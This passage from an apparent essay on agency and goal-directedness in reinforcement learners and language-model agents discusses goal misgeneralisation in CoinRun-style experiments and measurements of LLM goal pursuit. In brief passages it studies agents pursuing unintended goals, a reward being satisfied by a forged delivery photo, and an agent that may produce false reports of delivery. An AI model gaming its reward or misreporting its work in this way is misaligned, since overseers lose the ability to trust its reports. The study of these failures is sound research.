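A user can change a goal-conditioned policy's goal as easily as a thermostat's setting, and over a much wider range. But the policy learned what each goal code means from training. If room 7 was always the room with a blue door, going to room 7 and going to the blue door earned the same rewards, and the policy may have learned either goal. Finding out which requires separating the two, for example by painting room 7's door a different color.

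### Pursuing something other than the reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skilfully as before.

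They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: in changed conditions, the agent earns little reward because it competently pursues something else. An agent that fell into the first pit would also earn little, but that would be a failure of skill. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function or other, and the second treats it as a device that follows an arbitrary policy. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

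$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

so that the path is more probable under the first explanation.

The reward function was correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and going right was probably easier to learn. Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

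Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun agent's network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated value had learned to favour a particular location. Saying that the agent "wanted" to go right would therefore oversimplify. The agent also did slightly better than one that couldn't see the coin, so it hadn't ignored coins completely.

More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

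The risk is greatest when such levels are very rare in training and common afterwards, a case that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines formally. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1 per cent of training levels and 99 per cent of later ones. A policy that always runs to the end, and misses every coin placed elsewhere, succeeds in 99 per cent of training levels but only 1 per cent of later ones. Ordinary training does little to change this policy because it so rarely fails there. Minimax regret instead measures a policy by the level where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. By that standard the policy is already as bad as it can be during training, because in at least one level it gets nothing when it could have got the coin.

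The CoinRun agent had also stopped learning before the coin moved. A Q-learner that kept updating would lower its estimates for running to the end once doing so stopped earning reward. But this only works if it still receives the reward, and a deployed robot often has nobody to score its deliveries. *CoinRun* (2023) claims that its agent still pursued the coin while learning in levels where the coin was in new places and it received no information about rewards. The Q-learning update couldn't do this, because it can't compute a correction without a value for $r$.

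An agent's earlier training also affects what it pursues in new conditions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 different pairs.

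The agents behaved consistently, although they hadn't been trained to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players. For about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So there is probably no general rule about which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

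After a second round of training, agents still favoured features of their first object, even when the second object lacked them and only the second had earned any reward for 3 million steps. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's preferences considerably. A designer who replaces the reward function can therefore expect the agent to learn to earn the new reward, but in unfamiliar surroundings it may still head for what the old function rewarded.

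## Do reinforcement learning agents meet the standard?

An agent that keeps heading for an object long after its designer stopped rewarding it meets only the persistence condition, one of the five, by doing so. Reinforcement learning agents differ a good deal in which of the others they meet. In the table below, the fixed detour rule is Version B of the delivery robot. The frozen policy keeps no memory between attempts, and the continuing learner is a Q-learner that never stops updating and sometimes explores. The language-model agent uses a language model to choose each step of a task after reading the results of the earlier steps.

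| System | Goal persists | Means change under obstruction | Learns from consequences | Goal not fixed by sensors | Goal self-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed detour rule | Yes | If the rule covers it | No | Depends on its test of success | No |
| Frozen policy | Yes, though perhaps not the intended goal | If training covered it | Only during training | Unclear | No |
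| Continuing learner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on where the reward belongs | No |
| Goal-conditioned learner | Until its user changes it | Yes | Yes, while it trains | Depends on its test of success | No |
| Autotelic agent | For a time | Yes | Yes | Depends on its tests of success | Partly |
| Language-model agent | Mostly | Yes | Within a task | Unclear | Subgoals only |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Depends on the sense |

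A frozen policy can get past a locked door if its training included enough of them. In use it is then much like Version B, except that its detour came from training rather than from a programmer. Its goal is harder to identify. The CoinRun agent was persistent, running to the right-hand end of level after level, but an observer who thought its goal was the coin would have recorded a failure. It is also unclear whether a false reading could satisfy a frozen policy, because it no longer receives a reward and heads for whatever resembles its old target.

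An autotelic agent persists with a goal only for a time. Suppose the simulated arm that practises touching, pushing and stacking cubes has been pushing one cube with 60 per cent success, and somebody jams that cube. Once the arm's recent attempts have all failed, its success rate has fallen to zero, a change of 60 points. If stacking is still improving by 10 points and the other goals are not changing, the CURIOUS formula gives pushing a 74 per cent chance of selection, so the arm attempts it more often than before. But if the failures continue until the earlier attempts used for comparison are all failures too, the measured progress is zero and pushing's chance of selection drops to 5 per cent.

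The rat's last two entries are less certain than the rest of its row. The devaluation experiments showed that rats were not just responding to the lever, but they did not show whether a rat wants food or only a taste. The rat's hunger comes from its own need to stay alive, so the goal is its own in one sense, but the rat did not choose to be hungry.

By Ackoff's definitions, a learner with one fixed reward function is goal-seeking but not purposeful, because it chooses its behaviour but not the outcome. A goal-conditioned learner is multi-goal-seeking as long as its user picks the goal. Barandiaran and Moreno would exclude every machine in the table, because the machines' norms come from designers. Neither judgement depends on how well the system learns, so a Q-learner could get past every obstruction anyone devised and still fail both tests.

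### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reaches a more favourable verdict. He argues that reinforcement learning gives a system goals and that supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with the correct answers attached, does not. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action, which sets three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
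2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, pecking in that state brings palatable food, and the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs.

Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them too. During training, AlexNet gave each of 1,000 categories a probability for each picture, then adjusted its parameters towards the correct label. Some internal pattern came to correlate with pandas, and AlexNet learned to output "panda" when that pattern occurred. But it isn't natural to call AlexNet an agent. It has a function, as a heart does, but having a function isn't enough to make something an agent.

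AlexNet's training differs from reinforcement learning in two ways. Its feedback specified the correct output, whereas a reward only measures how well things went. Its answer also had no effect on which picture came next, whereas a reinforcement learner's action affects its later inputs. Butlin therefore amends Dretske's account so that an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning that is sensitive to *instrumental value*. This means the learning must use information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

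Suppose a robot can plug itself into a charger for an immediate reward of 0.1, which ends the episode, or pick up a key card for no immediate reward. The card opens a door, and two steps after taking it the robot reaches its destination and receives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the card is worth 0.81, so a Q-learner will come to prefer it to the charger. It has learned to take the card because of what the card leads to. AlexNet could not learn anything similar, because the labels it chooses do not affect which pictures it sees next.

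Butlin's condition excludes some systems that seem to pursue goals well. A planner that receives a complete map can work out that it needs the key card, but it hasn't learned this, so he doesn't count it as an agent. He also excludes most systems that solve *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and its choices don't affect the situation it faces next.

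Version C of the delivery robot is one of these systems. Every trip starts in the same place with the same two routes, and C only learns which of them works more often. It keeps its goal when the door is locked, finds another way in and remembers it, yet by Butlin's account it has no goal. C does lack something that his condition identifies, because it could never learn to accept a worse position now for a better one later, as James's frog does under the jar. But this is an extra ability, and it seems too strict to say that a robot without it has no goal.

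Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, sets a lower standard. He argues that an agent must control what it does, and that it gains this control by learning, as its designers give up theirs. His example is a game in which an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a defending program must move the same way to block it. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean and gradually learns which way to move for each one. If the attacker's moves don't depend on the defender's, this is close to a bandit problem, so Butlin would probably say that the defender has no goal. Räz grants it a rudimentary degree of agency. He agrees that a system isn't an agent just because its behavior depends on its past, so his standard also excludes a worn thermostat.

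### The policy, or the policy with its training

Once engineers freeze a policy, it can no longer learn. Butlin considers whether it is still an agent, which it isn't if agency requires the ability to learn in the right way, but is if agency requires producing outputs that came about in the right way. He prefers the second view because it lets a system's history set the standard for success. Evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood by preserving hearts that pumped. Learning similarly preserves actions that contribute to reward, and Butlin holds that this gives the whole system a goal.

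Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on its past. Suppose reinforcement learning produces a policy, and engineers then use supervised learning to train a second network to copy its choice in every situation. The two behave identically, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because the copy's training never used information about the effects of its outputs. He accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would likewise not be an agent straight away.

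The history may well explain why the first policy behaves as it does, but it is much less relevant to what happens next. If somebody blocks a corridor in a way that training never covered, the policy and its copy will fail in the same way and keep failing. Adaptive goal pursuit depends on whether any process that could correct the behaviour is still running.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer's *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* distinguishes reinforcement learners from rule-based programs by whether they acquire their abilities through practice. It compares a rule-based program's abilities to the fragility of glass, which depends on a stable molecular structure. A rule-based chess program that keeps losing to the same strategy will not develop a defence, because its rules stay the same. A reinforcement learner has to acquire its abilities by acting and receiving feedback, as a dog learns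 to sit on command.

But a dog gradually loses the habit of sitting on command if nobody asks it to, whereas a trained network keeps its skill without practice. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that the need for upkeep may be an advantage, because the continual adjustment that makes a musician go rusty also lets people cope with new circumstances. A frozen policy therefore resembles the dog in that it acquired its ability through training, but it keeps that ability without upkeep, as the glass does.

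One could instead define the agent as the policy together with its training process. This larger system can adapt to the blocked corridor, but what it includes depends on how the training works. A robot that updates its own parameters after each failure adapts by itself. But if the robot keeps failing until an engineer notices and starts another training run, the system that adapts includes the engineer, and the policy is only a part of it that she replaces.

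The field's standard theory makes it easy to overlook this difference. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is a fixed rule from states to actions. Much research therefore aims for algorithms that are guaranteed to find such a rule. A learner that finds one becomes a responsive system, and it loses nothing by this within the theory, which assumes that transition probabilities never change.

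A locked door fits into the theory only if the state records whether the door is locked. A fixed rule can then select the door when it is unlocked and a detour when it is locked. If the state leaves this out, locking the door creates a different decision process, and the old rule is the best policy for the previous process, which no longer applies. Abel and colleagues note that the field's standard textbook already describes an agent as always trying to increase its reward, without requiring it to reach the maximum.

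### Where the reward belongs

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning put the reward function in the environment, which sends the agent a number after each action. This seems wrong for an animal, because although a food pellet is outside the rat, its value to the rat depends on the rat. Adams and Dickinson, for example, made a food repulsive to rats without changing the pellets, by changing the rats themselves.

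A robot's goal may depend on which part of it counts as the agent. Suppose the delivery robot has a program that uses the camera to check whether the recipient has the parcel, then sends a reward to the part that learns. If the agent is only the learning part, the reward is an input like any other. The agent's goal is to make that number large, and a forged picture of a smiling recipient would achieve that goal. If the agent is the whole robot, the camera program is part of its own standard of success. Its goal could then be to get the parcel to the recipient, provided that it uses the picture as evidence and would reject one it had reason to think was forged.

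The boundary also affects whether the goal persists. If an engineer edits the program to reward speed instead of accuracy, the learning part still has the same goal in a changed environment, but the whole robot has a new goal. *Three Dogmas* notes that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, which helps to explain why nobody has settled where the boundary lies.

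The wider boundary is probably more useful for a robot that carries its reward program with it, because it helps predict what the robot will pursue in another building. The narrower one is more natural for a program that gets its score from a video game. Either boundary gives the same entry under "self-set", because the learning part cannot choose its reward function.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

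Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise this kind of difficulty. They claim that nobody can measure a system's agency except relative to a *reference frame*, which is a set of choices about how to describe the system. They take four conditions for agency largely from earlier work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each depends on such a choice:

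1. An agent has a boundary, but there are usually several reasonable places to draw it. A stick can count as part of the person who is using it to feel the way, or as part of the surroundings.
2. An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables the model includes.
3. An agent has goals. Any system with outputs can be described as having some goal, so an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
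4. An agent adapts what it does to its goals. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count.
5. Agency is the combination of these conditions, so it depends on the observer's choices too.

Version B illustrates the second premise because it seems to adapt if the model includes only the entrance it finally uses. For the third, Abel and colleagues cite a result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If a reward function always gives zero, every policy is optimal because all policies earn the same total. Someone could watch the delivery robot for years without ruling out that its reward is always zero. A rock could likewise have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always heats to 20 °C could have the goal of doing that.

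The fourth premise challenges the whole contrast between responding and adapting, because any learner can be redescribed as a fixed function of its history. Let $h_t$ be everything the system has observed, done and received up to time $t$:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, r_1, o_2, a_2, r_2, \dots, o_t).$$

If the system's starting parameters and update procedure are fixed, the history determines its current parameters and memory. Its action is therefore

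$$a_t = F(h_t),$$

where $F$ never changes. (If the learner sometimes acts at random, $F$ gives the probabilities of its actions.) Version C's improvement at the locked door then disappears from the description. $F$ always said to take the kitchen route after four failures at the door, and C has merely reached that part of its rule.

It is correct to describe both B and C as fixed functions, but they still differ. Suppose the door has always opened in one history and has stayed locked for the last four mornings in another. B tries the door first in both cases. C starts with the door in the first case and the kitchen in the second, because its own earlier actions had different consequences.

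The redescription does show that no sharp line separates learning from a sufficiently detailed built-in rule. A designer could have written "after four failures, use the kitchen" and produced the same behaviour in this building.

The other premises also support a weaker conclusion than the one Abel and colleagues draw. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they leave open how to choose one well and acknowledge that they have no formal proof. Whether a train hits the buffers doesn't depend on the frame of reference, even though its speed does. Once people agree on what the robot is, what it can sense and what counts as a delivery, an experiment can settle whether it gets round an obstruction.

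Experiments can also narrow down the goal, because changing the situation reveals more than watching alone. For example, moving the coin in CoinRun separated two goals that had looked identical throughout training.

### Choosing a model and finding a pattern

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, goes further and treats agency as something people attribute to a system in order to predict it. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. In his view, these attributions compress a complicated system into a manageable model, and a good model predicts well for its purpose.

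His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads through a maze and gradually withdraws from everything but the shortest path between pieces of food. If researchers cut that path, it soon finds the next best. Hallgren expects a developmental biologist to call this goal-directed, a cognitive scientist to deny it, and a computer scientist to see an optimisation process without an agent. A control theorist might describe the density $\rho_i$ of the mould in tube $i$ by

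$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} (\rho_j - \rho_i).$$

The first term pulls each tube towards a set point $\rho_i^*$, which depends on the nutrients available. The second spreads material between the tube and its neighbours, $N(i)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two effects.

Hallgren is right that people can use several of these models for different purposes, but some of the models make conflicting predictions. The equation contains no record of earlier mazes, so two moulds with the same densities and nutrients should behave alike, whatever their history. If a mould that had been through the maze before did reliably better than one that hadn't, the equation would be missing something. Whether the mould improves with experience is therefore a factual question, even if calling it an agent is a modelling choice.

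Dung holds a position of this kind in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. He agrees with Dennett that a system has a goal when ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. But he denies that the goal exists only relative to an interpreter, because the behaviour has an objective pattern that makes the ascription useful. A pocket calculator lacks this pattern, since it does not seek out or maintain any state. Butlin would have to reply to frame-dependence differently, because for him a system's goals depend on how it came to behave as it does, which is a matter of historical fact.

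Dung also thinks that one verdict on agency loses too much information. He gives a system a profile on five dimensions. A Q-learner in a simulated maze would score roughly as follows:

| Dimension | What raises the score | Q-learner in a simulated maze |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbance, then choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Low, because it works by habit |
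| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, learning, gaining new goals | Some, because it learns how to act |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Low, because its world is simulated |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value, over longer periods | Minimal |
| Intentionality | Holding beliefs and reflecting on them as reasons | None |

The first entry is low because a Q-learner stores the value of each action but has no separate record of what the action brings about. Dung therefore counts it as acting from habit, like an overtrained rat. A learner that also models its environment can score higher. A profile can also be uneven. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on everything else.

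A system can have a goal that its designers did not intend without having set that goal for itself. On Dung's account of autonomy, a highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right fits that description, because its designers wanted it to get the coin. But the agent did not choose this goal either. It came from an accident in the training levels.

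### Language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has fixed parameters while it works. Its user states the goal in words, and the text of the task so far records what it has tried and what happened. Engineers built this system as a fixed function of its history, but that does not by itself rule out adaptation. If a message saying that the door is locked makes the agent choose the kitchen, its failure has changed its means, as Version C's did.

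What the agent keeps for later depends on the system around the model. If today's agent writes "main door locked" in a file that tomorrow's agent reads, the model and file together have learned something that the model alone has not.

In 2022, Butlin did not count basic language models as agents. They learn to predict the next word in existing text, so their outputs during training do not affect what they read next. He noted that developers sometimes train them further by reinforcement learning. That training seems to satisfy his condition if it covers whole tasks, in which each action changes what the model reads next and the reward depends on the result. A language-model agent trained this way could have goals in his sense even though its parameters do not change during use.

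Measuring how strongly such an agent pursues its goal is difficult, because failure may only mean that the task was too hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow. If $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ the result of choosing at random, and $R_c$ the best result its measured abilities would permit, its goal-directedness is

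$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices would average 15 cm, and the model measures well enough to average 17 cm. If its towers average 16.4 cm, it achieved 1.4 cm of a possible 2 cm gain, so its score is 0.7. A model that measures less accurately could build shorter towers and still score 1 if it made full use of its ability.

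More measurements make a better tower possible. The typical error was a tenth of a block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block, and averaging 16 measurements reduces that to 0.2 cm. Yet every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

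Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by making a tower collapse once it reached a certain height. The models could give up or rebuild, and their readiness to rebuild broadly matched their other scores, except in the Gemini models. In another task, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. No model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all their ability. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to close the gap in the measuring task.

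These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about later models. The method also measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. A model whose training favoured short answers may have stopped measuring because it was also pursuing brevity.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a more recent but small model, GPT-OSS-20B, a version of the locked-door problem. The model moved through a grid one square at a time and had to fetch a key to open the door to its goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs. This is good evidence that it can choose a subgoal, but weaker evidence that it can change its approach. The model could see the whole grid, and its instructions explained the key and the door, so it never had to discover that its usual route had failed. Arghal and colleagues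 observed that language-model agents, including leading ones, did poorly in grids they could only partly see, often returning to places they had already been.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still collected the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Langosco and colleagues' agent had a similar fault, collecting more keys than it had chests to open, but nobody had given that agent its goal in words.

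Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, which it did with about 70 per cent accuracy. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been pursuing its goal with an inaccurate map. But the reconstructed maps are blurred, so a wrong move will sometimes be right on them by chance. Changing the model's activity at a single layer also failed to change its moves reliably, so the experiment did not establish that the model relies on these maps.

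They wanted this internal evidence because behaviour alone often leaves the goal uncertain. They cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Rajcic and Søgaard, for the view that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or several agents interact. Stating the goal in words doesn't remove the uncertainty. An agent told to "make sure Ann gets the parcel" may have learned to produce reports of successful delivery instead, if its training rewarded those reports. An experimenter could test which goal it learned by letting a report go through while the parcel stays in the corridor, and showing the agent a picture of the parcel there. An agent that goes back for the parcel is treating the report as evidence about the delivery.

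The case that the agent sets its own goals is weaker. It chooses subgoals, such as fetching the key, but they depend on what its user asked for. Dung notes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, so it lacks even minimal autonomy. An engineer could add a timer that prompts the model every morning to find something useful to do. The combined system would then start work without anyone's help, and the model would choose the day's task, but the instruction to be useful would still come from the engineer.
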